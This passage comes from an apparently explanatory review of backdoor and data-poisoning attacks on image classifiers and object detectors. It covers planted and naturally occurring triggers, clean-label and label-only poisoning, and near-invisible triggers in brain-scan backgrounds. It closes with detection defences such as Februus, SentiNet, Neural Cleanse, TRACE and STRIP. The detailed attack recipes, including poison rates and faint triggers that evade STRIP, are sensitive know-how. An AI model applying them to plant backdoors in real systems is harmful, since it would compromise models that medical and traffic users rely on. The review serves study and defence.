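This is weaker evidence than the skin-lesion experiment because the patterns came from a search through the model's responses and were not photographs of a cake. Such a search can also find a powerful patch for a model without a backdoor, as Brown and colleagues showed with their toaster sticker. Pasting in one of the actual cake pictures, or training a model without the 798 copies, would test the explanation more directly.

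### Intent, rarity and relevance

The red square was planted on purpose and the horse tag was not, but that difference concerns only how the data came about. If an attacker had added the tags to the same horse pictures, the training set and the resulting model would be the same. Intent is also a weak indicator of danger. Some deliberately added correlations are benign, such as the watermark described in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, which owners train into a model to prove that it is theirs. Meanwhile, anyone who knows about the coloured patches could exploit them by placing one beside a lesion.

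Rarity does not reliably distinguish planted triggers from misleading features that occur naturally. The tag is on a fifth of the horse pictures and the coloured patches are in nearly half of the benign images, so both are much more common than most planted triggers. But the birthday cake, at 0.03%, is much rarer than the red square that Khaddaj and colleagues put on 1% of CIFAR-10.

However, a trigger's frequency affects what an ordinary test can detect. Unlike a planted trigger, the coloured patches also appear in the test images, always beside benign lesions, so a network that relies on them scores higher. Nauta and colleagues' first network classified 75.0% of all benign test images correctly, but only 53.7% of those without a patch.

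The patches explain only part of this gap. When Nauta and colleagues painted out the patches, the network still classified 78.8% of those images correctly, compared with 99.9% before. They note that the lesions photographed with patches may have been easier to recognise as benign.

The problem with a trigger is better described as its irrelevance to the object. The red square, the horse tag and the coloured patches are all irrelevant to the labelled object, whereas antlers on a deer are not. But this criterion doesn't separate planted triggers from natural ones, and it can be hard to apply. Nauta and colleagues mention that rulers appear more often in pictures of malignant lesions. A ruler is not part of the lesion, but if doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, its presence gives some information about the diagnosis. It would give none in a clinic that measured every lesion.

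### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues propose strength as the criterion and define it exactly. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears or a red square. They measure a model's output on an image by the margin, the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. For a poisoned image, the labelled class is the attacker's target.

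Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when the training set contains exactly k images with that feature, not counting the image under test. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) - g(k)

A feature's strength is how much one more training example containing it changes the model's output. Adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed's features are strong. One more picture with grass in it changes very little, so grass is a weak feature.

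Measuring strength directly requires training many models. In the red-square experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000, each on a random half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The number of poisoned images in each half, out of 500 in total, varied by chance, so the researchers grouped the models by this number and averaged each group's margins on images the models had not trained on. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned training images, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

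A random half contains 250 of the 500 poisoned images on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so nearly all of the models were trained on between 215 and 285 of them. The experiment therefore does not show how much the first few poisoned images matter.

The paper then assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that at a chosen fraction of the poisoned images, its strength exceeds that of every other feature found in the same number of images. The reasoning is that a model trained without poisoned images rarely gives the target label to triggered images, so g(0) is low. If the attack succeeds, g(p) is high, where p is the total number of poisoned images, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p.

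The assumption's weak point is that the steep part may lie somewhere the researchers don't measure. They tested it in eight experiments by estimating how strongly each training image responded to added poison, then checking whether poisoned images ranked above clean ones. In seven experiments, a random poisoned image outranked a random clean one at least 97% of the time. One of the seven used a clean-label attack that barely worked, lowering accuracy from 86.9% on clean images to 75.6% on triggered ones.

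In the eighth experiment the figure was 60.9%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had poisoned 5% of the images, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned examples. With that many, the models learned the trigger so well that further examples made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, even though the attack reduced accuracy on triggered images to 12.9%. When the researchers used random 30% subsets, with about 750 poisoned images each, the figure rose to 99.3%.

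Strength therefore depends on how much of the pattern the model has already seen, and an attacker who poisons more images can make the trigger look weaker. Strength also doesn't indicate where a feature came from. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, arguing that if a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. They use the assumption that the planted feature is the strongest to find and remove the most suspicious training images, whatever their origin.

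### Attacks that change only the labels

An attacker can also use a feature already in the pictures as the trigger and change only the labels. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for everyday objects that could serve this purpose. For example, if pencils appear in many photographs of desks, notebooks and glasses, an attacker could make the pencil a trigger by relabeling every picture that contains one.

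The researchers searched ImageNet and Open Images, a collection whose labels list every object in a picture. They mapped each collection as a network in which the points are objects and the lines show how many pictures contain both objects. A promising trigger has strong connections to many other objects, but those objects should seldom appear together, or the model may link one of them to the target label instead. The researchers left out human features such as eyes and hands, which are so common that they would often set off the backdoor by accident.

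To qualify as a trigger, an object needed at least five classes that each had 200 pictures without it and 50 with it. By one measure of how well connected an object is, 15 objects in ImageNet and four in Open Images qualified, including jeans, doormats, rulers, wheels and chairs.

Wenger and colleagues then trained classifiers on sets of about ten classes, poisoning 20% of the training data. With the three best-connected triggers in Open Images, the models gave the target label to an average of 68% of the pictures containing the trigger. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. With jeans as the trigger, the attack success rate was 75%. On ImageNet, the average success rate was 58%.

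These rates are modest given how much of the data was poisoned. Jeans vary in colour, size and position, unlike a planted square, which looks the same in every picture. The experiments also did not control where the trigger was. A chain-link fence often crosses the animal behind it, while a chair may stand well away from the labelled lamp.

The paper calls these objects natural backdoor triggers, but unlike the horse tag, they are linked to the target label only because of the attacker. Models trained on the correct labels gave the target label to 0% of the pictures with the trigger.

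*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) extends the idea to a feature that no person would notice. In the paper's simplest example, every picture in a dataset taken on a cloudy day has the target label, so a model may learn to associate clouds with that label. In the experiments, the feature was a weighted sum of the pixels in the bottom right corner. The attacker gave the target label to the 5% of training images with the highest sums. At test time, some images naturally have a high sum, and small changes to the corner can raise it in others.

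| Data and model | Success on images that already have the feature | Success on images altered to have it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 61.1% | 76.6% |

The rate without an attack is about 10%. On CIFAR-10 the corner was 3×3 pixels, so the trigger was usually in the background. An ordinary patch of that size can reach a 100% success rate with a fifth of the poisoned data. One likely reason for the difference is that a patch is either present or absent, whereas the weighted sum varies continuously. Images just below the cut-off keep their correct labels, so the model has to learn a fine distinction. The paper also limits how much the attacker may change a test image, which lowers the success rate on altered images.

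The MNIST experiment used a 16-by-16 square, which covers part of the digit, because the corner itself is blank in most of the images. A blank corner is a good place to plant a pixel, but an attacker who can change only labels can't use it to choose which images to relabel, because blank corners all look the same.

In an earlier label-only attack, Chen and colleagues (2022) relabelled pictures containing a particular combination of things, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that this is not a traditional backdoor, because the attacker cannot add the combination to an arbitrary picture. This seems an odd distinction, because a model that responds to the combination is equally unreliable however hard the combination is to arrange. The difficulty mainly affects how often an attacker can exploit it.

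### Medical images with a constant background

In medical images, the background itself can be the trigger. Brain scans show the head against black, and the black pixels have the value zero in every scan. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, changed these zeros to ones, a difference too small to see. They did this to scans without a visible tumour and labelled them "tumour". These scans made up 10% of the data. The attack succeeded on 100% of the triggered test scans with a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer. The networks' accuracy on the validation images was between 98% and 99%.

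The black background is the same in scans with and without tumours, so a model trained on clean data cannot learn anything from it, and it is not a natural trigger. Because it never varies, a tiny change is enough to plant one, as the theory of Seddik and Seddik would predict. The change also covers the whole background rather than a small patch. If half of a 224-by-224 image is black and brightness runs from 0 to 255, changing all of the black pixels by one has the same overall size, as a vector, as changing a single pixel by about 60% of the full range. Ordinary rescaling that sets the darkest value in each image to zero could erase the trigger, but Nikulins and colleagues trained their models without such rescaling.

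Their experiment with skin lesions used pen marks that doctors had left on the skin. They collected 335 marked pictures from the ISIC archive, of which 294 showed benign lesions and 41 malignant ones, and labelled all of them "malignant". These made up 10% of the malignant class, or 5% of all the images. The resulting model classified 96% of the marked test pictures as malignant, and its overall test accuracy was 95%.

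Before the relabelling, 12% of the pen-marked lesions were malignant, compared with 11% of lesions in the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues used, so a pen mark was probably a weak clue to the diagnosis. The coloured patches in the same archive already appeared only beside benign lesions, so no attacker had to link them to a diagnosis.

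## Is a classifier that relies on the background easier to backdoor?

The coloured patches beside benign skin lesions can mislead a classifier without any attacker. It is tempting to conclude that a classifier which relies on such things is already halfway to having a backdoor. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The classifier uses evidence from the background.
2. A patch that lies wholly off the object is evidence in the background.
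3. The patch can therefore change the classifier's prediction.
4. The classifier is therefore more exposed to backdoor attacks than one that ignores backgrounds.

"Exposed" could mean two things here. A classifier trained on clean data might already give the attacker's label when the patch appears. Or an attacker might need less poisoned data, or a fainter patch, to plant a backdoor. The argument could be right about only one of these.

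### Exposure without poisoning

Seddik and Seddik have a formula for the case without poison. In the example with cats and dogs, the attacker wants the model to classify patched cats as dogs. A linear classifier trained on clean data does this at a rate of

success = Φ(-S - αTρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. As before, S is the strength of the class signal and αT the size of the trigger, both in units of within-class variation. The new quantity is

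ρ = μ'Σ⁻¹v / (ST)

which lies between -1 and 1. The clean classifier's weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, so ρ measures how much weight the classifier already gives to the patch's direction. If ρ is zero, adding the patch doesn't change the score. A negative ρ means that the patch moves the score towards "dog", and a positive ρ means that it moves the score towards "cat".

When S = 1.5 and αT = 10, the success rate at ρ = 0 is 6.7%, the same rate at which the classifier mistakes ordinary cats for dogs. At ρ = -0.3 it is 93%. The argument can therefore be right about clean classifiers, although Seddik and Seddik point out that this is not a backdoor, because the attacker has not poisoned anything.

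At ρ = 0.3 the success rate is about 0.0003%. The classifier gives the patch's direction as much weight as at -0.3, but the patch makes cats easier to recognise. Background reliance helps the attacker only if the patch resembles evidence for the target label. For example, a blue patch might make the classifier label a landbird "waterbird", but it would make the reverse attack harder.

A plain square is unlikely to have a large positive or negative ρ. Suppose that the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image vary independently and are equally informative, some being higher for cats and others for dogs. A three-by-three square changes 27 of them. If its colours are unrelated to what the classifier has learned, the effects mostly cancel, so ρ is typically about 0.02 or -0.02 and the success rate is between about 5% and 9%. An attacker who fits all 27 values to the classifier can reach a ρ of -0.09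 and a success rate of 29%. Real pixels are neither independent nor equally informative, but the example shows why a classifier might use the background and still hardly respond to a red square in it.

### Plain patches and fitted ones

Object detectors show the same difference. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) tested YOLOv2, which processes the whole image at once, so it can use a car's surroundings to detect the car. They put a patch covering just under 6% of the image in the top left corner and kept only images in which the patch overlapped no object of the attacked class. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there.

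The score was 76.0 without a patch, 76.3 with a white patch and 76.2 with a random-noise patch. It fell to 55.4 when the researchers adjusted the patch's pixels for each image to hide one class of object.

A patch in the corner hid objects elsewhere in the image, so YOLOv2 must use context. But the white patch and the noise had no effect. A detector can therefore use background evidence without responding to the kind of patch that most backdoor attackers use.

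Even fitted patches were less effective at producing a particular wrong label, which is what a backdoor trigger has to do. Saha and colleagues fitted patches to make the detector label every object as one chosen class, then scored the detector as if that label were correct. The score rose only from 0 to 18.6.

### Detectors that use less context

Saha and colleagues also trained detectors to use less context, and their test of these detectors is the best evidence that background reliance matters even without poisoning. For each detector, they fitted a separate patch for each class and tried it on new images.

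| Detector | mAP without the patch | mAP with the patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Penalty on influence from outside the object's box | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |
| Trained on objects pasted into other scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| Smallest possible filters in the later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 |

The patch lowered the ordinary detector's scores the most. Its score on aeroplanes, which usually appear against the sky, fell from 79.3 to 29.7, while that of the detector trained on pasted objects fell from 79.9 to 70.8. In pasted-object training, as with Xiao and colleagues' random backgrounds, the scene is no longer a reliable clue to the object.

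However, the comparison has two problems. The two detectors that lost least were also much worse to begin with. The penalty also shrinks the gradients that link a detection to the rest of the image, and the researchers used gradients to fit their patches, so they may have failed to find an effective patch for this detector even though one exists. A similar penalty applied to the input pixels helped little, and that detector still lost 16.8 points.

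The small filters are a different kind of change because a filter that covers only one position cannot bring in information from its neighbours, so the later layers can no longer spread the patch's influence across the image. A detector that cannot receive information from the corner is safe from a patch there, but this doesn't show that a detector that uses the corner only a little is also safe.

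All of these results concern adversarial patches fitted to a finished model, not triggers planted during training.

### Removing the background

Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, blacked out the background. They trained classifiers on either whole or masked images, then attacked them by changing each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range. The table gives the accuracy under attack. The researchers trained the "hardened" networks on adversarial examples.

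| Images and training | Whole images | Masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, ordinary training | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Everyday objects, hardened | 30.8% | 53.6% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary training | 18.7% | 38.4% |
| Traffic signs, hardened | 55.3% | 64.6% |

Masking helped in every case, but in a masked image the attacker could change only the object's pixels. The object made up about 56% of the image for everyday objects and 25% for traffic signs. The masked networks may have done better only because the attacker had fewer pixels to change. On everyday objects with ordinary training, the attack reduced accuracy to 3.0% without touching the background, so networks that had never been trained on a background were about as easy to fool as those trained with one.

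Masking also raised the hardened networks' accuracy on unattacked images of everyday objects from 61.5% to 72.9%, which probably explains part of the gain. The experiment used masks prepared in advance, whereas a deployed system would have to find the object in an image an attacker had already altered.

Background pixels can matter even to classifiers that withstand ordinary adversarial examples. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) fooled such classifiers by allowing much larger changes to the background than to the object. They did not compare classifiers that rely more on the background with ones that rely less.

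Using context can also protect a model if the patch is on the object. *Auto-Context R-CNN* (2018) describes a detector designed to gather evidence from around each object. It did better than the detector it was compared with when the researchers put patches over the centres of the objects. This would be expected if the surroundings make up for the evidence the patch hides. Background reliance might therefore help or hinder an attacker, depending on where the attacker puts the patch.

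### What poisoning changes

A backdoor can work even if the classifier did not rely on the patch before the attack. In the digit experiment of Gu and colleagues, the backdoor worked with a bright pixel in a corner that is dark in every clean image.

A classifier therefore doesn't have to rely on the background already for a backdoor to work, but such reliance could still make the attacker's job easier. Seddik and Seddik give exact formulas for any value of ρ. The table shows their results for S = 1.5 and αT = 10. The poison rates are fractions of the cat images, not of all images.

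| ρ | Clean data | 1% poisoned, linear classifier | 0.1% poisoned, feature learning | 1% poisoned, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.3 | 93% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| 0 | 6.7% | 40% | 83% | 94% |
| 0.3 | under 0.001% | 1% | 49% | 91% |

For a linear classifier, the outcome after poisoning still depends largely on what it learned from the clean data. With feature learning, the difference between the best and worst cases is 48 percentage points when 0.1% of the training data is poisoned, but only seven points at 1%. If these calculations carry over to real networks, a classifier's prior reliance on the background should matter most when the attacker can poison very few images.

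Poison narrows the gap because training corrects errors. When ρ is -0.3, the clean model already classifies most patched cats as dogs, which matches the attacker's labels and leaves little error to correct. When ρ is 0.3, the patch makes cats look even more like cats to the model, so the error is larger. For very small amounts of poison, the weight on the squared feature grows about 13 times as fast at ρ = 0.3 as at ρ = -0.3. As the trigger gets stronger, the success rate with feature learning approaches the same ceiling for every ρ, which is 98.5% for 1% poison.

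The calculation takes the direction of the squared feature as given, so it leaves out one way prior reliance might help. A real network with many features for what appears in the corners of photographs might learn to detect the patch sooner.

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) measured how often the same kind of trigger succeeded with and without poisoning. The triggers were faint patterns fitted to push networks towards the target label. On a classifier trained on clean data, they succeeded between 41% and 76% of the time, depending on which other network the researchers had used to make them. With 1% of the training data poisoned, they succeeded between 82% and 97% of the time.

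The patterns that worked best on the clean classifier also tended to work best on the backdoored one, so a trigger may work better if the clean classifier already responds to it. But these patterns cover the whole image, including the object. The comparison also didn't include a pattern that the clean classifier ignored, and such a pattern might have done just as well, since plain patches can also succeed at this poison rate.

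### When other evidence gets in the way

Strong background evidence might even make a backdoor harder to plant. Clean-label attacks show why most clearly. In the two-input model, a patched cat labelled "dog" raises the patch's weight at a rate of 0.993. A correctly labelled patched dog that the model classifies just as confidently raises it at a rate of 0.007, about 150 times more slowly. The model already classifies the dog correctly, so using the patch would barely reduce its loss.

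Turner, Tsipras and Mądry's *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found this problem in practice. They put a small pattern in the corner of correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, trying each of the ten classes as the target. Even when they patched 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. When the labels were false, about 75 patched images were enough for a very effective attack.

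Turner and colleagues then made the objects in the patched images harder for a network to recognise, while keeping the labels believable to a person. One method was to change the pixels adversarially. With 75 images altered this way, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. After training, the loss on these images was low with the pattern and high without it, so the network was relying on the pattern to classify them.

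Making the images harder to classify did not always strengthen the attack. A little random noise increased its success, but a lot reduced it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a network trained on very noisy images with the pattern added learns to use the pattern only when no clear object is present. Test images do contain a clear object, so the pattern has to outweigh it.

*Checkerboard* (2026) also treats the strength of the target class's own features as an obstacle to clean-label attacks. It reports strong results with a trigger calculated from a formula, so the size of the obstacle depends partly on the trigger.

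Neither paper varied how much the network relied on backgrounds, but the same reasoning should apply to any evidence for the correct label, including grass behind a dog. Suppose the grass supplies half of a patched dog's score of 5. If the classifier ignored the grass, the score would be 2.5 and training on the image would raise the patch's weight about 11 times as fast. The classifier would then be easier to backdoor with correctly labelled images, unless it compensated by becoming better at recognising dogs, which it may well do.

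When the poisoned training images have false labels, the patch competes with the rest of the image mainly at test time. To make the classifier label a cat as "dog", the patch has to outweigh all the evidence for "cat", which may include a sofa in the background. If the classifier ignores sofas, the patch has less evidence to outweigh.

### What a backdoor does need

An off-object patch can work only if background pixels can affect the prediction. Borji (2020) notes in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* that a visible patch has no effect if the system correctly separates the object and removes the background during training or testing.

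A network trained on random backgrounds still receives every pixel, so it can learn to use the background again if a patch there always appears with the label "dog".

A better argument for the common claim is that training on random backgrounds might teach a network to suppress everything around the object, including things that were not in its training images. If the poisoned training then changed only the last layers, the earlier layers would still suppress the patch, and the last layers would have little to learn from. This would fit Wenger and colleagues' weaker results with triggers off the face, since they retrained only the last two layers. If the attacker's data can change the whole network, the suppression should give less protection, because training can undo it.

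### The nearest direct test

No published experiment appears to have varied how much a classifier relies on the background and then measured how easily an attacker could backdoor it with the same patch placed outside the object. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It studies what happens when training methods meant to reduce reliance on misleading features are applied to poisoned data.

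The researchers used Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images, with most landbirds on land and most waterbirds on water. The trigger was a white square, 25 pixels wide, near the bottom right corner. They added it to images of landbirds and labelled them "waterbird", poisoning 1% of the training set.

One of the methods, Just Train Twice, trains a first network, collects the images it misclassifies, and repeats those images 100 times when training a second network. Because the first network often misclassifies waterbirds on land, the second trains on them much more often and relies less on the background. But the first network also misclassifies the patched landbirds, since their labels are false. The method collected 94.6% of the waterbirds on land and 98.5% of the patched images.

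The other method, GEORGE, groups similar images and gives more weight to small groups. For both methods, the researchers also ran a version that gave the patched images no extra weight.

| Method | Attack success, method as designed | Attack success, no extra weight on patched images |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| GEORGE | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Both columns come from methods that reduce background reliance, so comparing them does not show that reducing reliance makes backdoors easier to plant. The columns differ mainly in the amount of poison. For Just Train Twice, the paper's figures imply that patched images made up about 11% of the second network's training images when the method repeated them, and about 0.1% when it did not.

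The researchers also didn't include a network with ordinary training and the same trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method made the backdoor easier to plant. And they didn't check that the square missed the bird in every image.

Varying the number of repetitions revealed no consistent relation between reliance on the background and attack success. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background is a rough guide to reliance, since a network that relies more on the background usually does worse on it. With 20 repetitions, this accuracy was 72.3% and the attack succeeded 66.6% of the time. With 100 repetitions, accuracy rose to 78.0% and attack success fell to 20.4%, as the common claim would predict. But with 150 repetitions, accuracy was lower than in either case, at 64.6%, and the attack succeeded only 29.4% of the time. The results for 150 repetitions also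 varied a great deal from run to run.

The study does show that a developer who reduces background reliance by emphasising the images a network gets wrong may also be emphasising an attacker's images.

### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test could use the cut-out objects and backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues. One group of networks would train on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class, and the other on the same objects on backgrounds from random classes. Because both groups train on composites, pasting can't explain a difference between them. Before any poisoning, researchers would measure each network's background gap to confirm that the two groups differ.

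They would then add the patches, change the labels, and continue training each network on its own kind of composite. The order matters because replacing the backgrounds after adding the patches would delete the patches outside the object.

The researchers should keep the patch in the same place throughout, because Li and colleagues found that triggers are sensitive to small shifts. With composites, they can easily compare on-object and off-object patches by pasting the object either under the patch or away from it. They should also leave out random flips and crops, which made a trigger in a single corner almost useless in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

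The networks should have the same design and training settings, with several networks in each group. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that attack success varies widely with the network's design, the trigger pattern and the regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Some forms of regularisation had no effect on the backdoor or strengthened it slightly. Random backgrounds might themselves act as regularisation. This is another reason to test patches on the object as well, since an effect unrelated to the background should also appear there.

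The poison rates should run from zero to about 1%, which is roughly 450 of the 45,405 training images. At zero, the experiment measures exposure without poisoning. The low rates are the most informative, because a patch that succeeds 100% of the time in both groups cannot reveal a difference. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Off-object patch | On-object patch |
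|---|---|---|
| Existing background reliance makes the backdoor easier to plant | More success in networks trained on same-class backgrounds, especially at low poison rates | Little or no difference |
| The network only has to be able to use background pixels | Little or no difference once there is enough poison to learn from | Little or no difference |
| Background evidence competes with the patch | More success in networks trained on random backgrounds | More success in networks trained on random backgrounds |

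Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. One is a second patch, cut from a typical background of the target class. If networks trained on same-class backgrounds are easier to backdoor with a square of grass but not with a red square, the difference comes from the patch's resemblance to familiar evidence rather than from a general weakness to anything in the background. The other is to repeat the experiment while retraining only the last layers. A difference that appears only then would suggest that the earlier layers of networks trained on random backgrounds suppress the patch, and that retraining the whole network removes this protection.

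## Finding and neutralising a trigger that lies outside the object

Someone checking a downloaded classifier for a backdoor usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, and testing on clean images won't reveal it. But a trigger works on almost any picture. The patch in the running example makes the classifier output "dog" for trucks, horses and cats, on grass or on snow, whereas a floppy ear pasted onto a truck will rarely do so. Most detection methods therefore look for evidence that has the same effect regardless of the object and the scene.

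### Covering the part that decides the prediction

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, remove the most influential part of every incoming image, whether or not it contains a trigger:

1. The classifier processes the image as usual. For a stop sign with a sticker, a backdoored model might output "speed limit".
2. A technique called Grad-CAM turns this prediction into a heatmap. It measures how strongly each feature in the last convolutional layer affects the predicted class's score, multiplies the features by these strengths and adds them up at each location. Negative totals become zero.
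3. The software rescales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and covers the regions above a threshold with a plain box.
4. A second network, trained to fill holes in unlabelled pictures, paints over the box.
5. The classifier processes the repaired image, and this second output is the final one.

The researchers set the threshold once for each task, choosing it to remove as large a region as possible while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy on held-out images. Leaving the hole empty instead of filling it in by painting lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

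| Images | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

The triggers in these experiments included a flower in the middle of a sign and a tattoo on a face, so the method can remove a patch from the object itself. A background patch should be easier to remove, because covering a corner of grass hides none of the object and grass is simple to repaint. A backdoor that responded to the trigger only on certain people's faces was harder to remove, and its success rate fell from 98% to 15%.

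### Pasting the region onto other pictures

Februus changes images without checking whether they contain a trigger. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) also starts from a heatmap, but it tests the highlighted region by pasting it onto a set of clean images. If most of these images then receive the same label as the original, the region is probably a trigger, because an ordinary image region, such as part of a dog, would seldom have this effect.

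Heatmaps can cover too much of an image, such as both a patch and the face next to it. Chou and colleagues therefore look for other classes that could match parts of the image, make heatmaps for those classes, and subtract any shared regions from the original heatmap.

A large region can also cause mistakes simply by hiding what is underneath. As a control, the researchers paste on the same shape filled with noise and record how confident the classifier remains. A trigger fools the classifier on many pictures, while noise of the same shape has little effect. The researchers use clean images to learn the usual range of both measurements, the number of pictures misclassified and the confidence under noise, and flag any image outside it.

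Averaged over three kinds of attack, Chou and colleagues detected 96.2% of the malicious images and correctly passed 95.4% of the clean ones. At those rates, if only one image in 1,000 contained a trigger, the method would raise about 48 false alarms for each real detection. A flag also doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, since one of the three attacks used adversarial patches on networks that nobody had tampered with.

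### Reconstructing an unknown patch

Both of these methods need an image that contains the trigger. Neural Cleanse, designed by Wang and colleagues, needs only the model and some clean images. It searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign every image to a given class.

The search uses the same description of a patch as before, x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d, where m is the mask and d holds the patch's colours. The entries of m can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the search can adjust them gradually. For a candidate label t, it looks for the m and d that minimise

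loss(t, f(x')) + λ|m|

over the clean images x. Here f(x') is the model's output and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The first term favours patches that produce the label t, and the second favours small ones. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

It repeats this for every label. To turn every picture into a cat, a patch normally has to be fairly large. But if the model has a backdoor for "dog", the smallest patch for that label need be no larger than the attacker's. Suppose a ten-class model gives these patch sizes, in pixels:

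9, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85, 90

The median patch size is 73.5 pixels, and the median distance from it is 7.5. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its patch size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median distance. The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations for normally distributed data. The 9-pixel patch has an index of 5.8, and no other patch exceeds 1.5. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2.

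Their main test used an off-object trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. They chose the corner so that the square would not hide any important part of the face or sign. They also tested two backdoored models from another group, which had larger triggers. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean versions had an index below 2.

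For the models with the white square, the reconstructed patches appeared in the correct corner. On traffic signs, the patch measured 14.7 pixels, compared with 16 for the original. On one face-recognition model, it was only 171 pixels out of 576, so the model evidently did not need the whole square. The search can be slow, and took 5.2 hours for a model that distinguishes 1,283 people.

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small compared with the patches for other labels. On traffic signs, it failed to detect square triggers that covered more than about a fifth of the image. Background patches in most experiments are far smaller, but the method has other difficulties. When Abad and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 models with a green square in the middle of the image as the trigger, it identified the backdoor and its target label in ResNet and AlexNet. It detected a backdoor in GoogLeNet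 but identified the wrong target label, and it missed the backdoor in VGG. *Pick your Poison* (2023) also reports that the search can settle on a poor solution and miss the patch backdoors it was designed to find.

### Changing the scene around the trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that works on any object. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, tested whether a trigger also works in any scene. They cut out ordinary objects and a trigger that backdoored detectors report as a person, then placed each on ten backgrounds. Across three detectors, confidence in the trigger stayed nearly constant, while confidence in the ordinary objects varied with the background.

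This test works because ordinary detectors rely on context, so their confidence in a car varies with the background while their confidence in the trigger stays steady. If a detector ignored backgrounds completely, its confidence in both would be equally steady, and the test could not distinguish them. Background reliance may therefore help a defender find a backdoor, even if it also helps an attacker plant one.

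Cutting out every object takes too long in practice, so the TRACE method blends each new background faintly over the whole picture and measures how much the detector's confidence varies. Faint blending would also suit a classifier whose trigger is a patch in the corner of the image, since replacing the background outright would delete the patch.

Some triggers make objects disappear from the detector's output, which leaves no confidence to measure. To find these, TRACE pastes a stop sign at many positions in the picture. The detector normally recognises a stop sign wherever it is, so a sharp fall in its confidence around one spot suggests a trigger there.

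TRACE's results on MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, were good but not conclusive. For triggers that create a false object, it ranked a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one 91% of the time with the YOLO detector, 83% with DETR and 77% with Faster R-CNN. The recommended settings also require about 80 extra detector runs per picture.

STRIP, an older method for classifiers, mixes images much more strongly. It blends the suspect image with each of many clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 100 clean images, each mixed in equal parts with the suspect one. The trigger was a five-by-five patch in the bottom right corner, present in 10% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, STRIP rated patched images as more suspicious than clean ones in 99.96% of comparisons.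 The figure was 86.8% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and 13.8% for a faint whole-image trigger designed to resist detection. With that faint trigger, STRIP usually rated clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

### Where heatmaps help

Februus and SentiNet can work only if the heatmap finds the patch. Abad and colleagues tested whether it does, using a black square in the top left corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, which is usually background. They poisoned 2% of the training images and compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from clean and backdoored versions of four networks.

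In GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG, the clean network's heatmap stayed where it was when the researchers added the square. The backdoored network's heatmap moved towards the square, more clearly in ResNet and VGG than in GoogLeNet. In AlexNet, the heatmap spread over the whole picture, possibly because the network had learned the backdoor poorly. The comparison rests on example pictures, so it doesn't show how often heatmaps reveal a patch.

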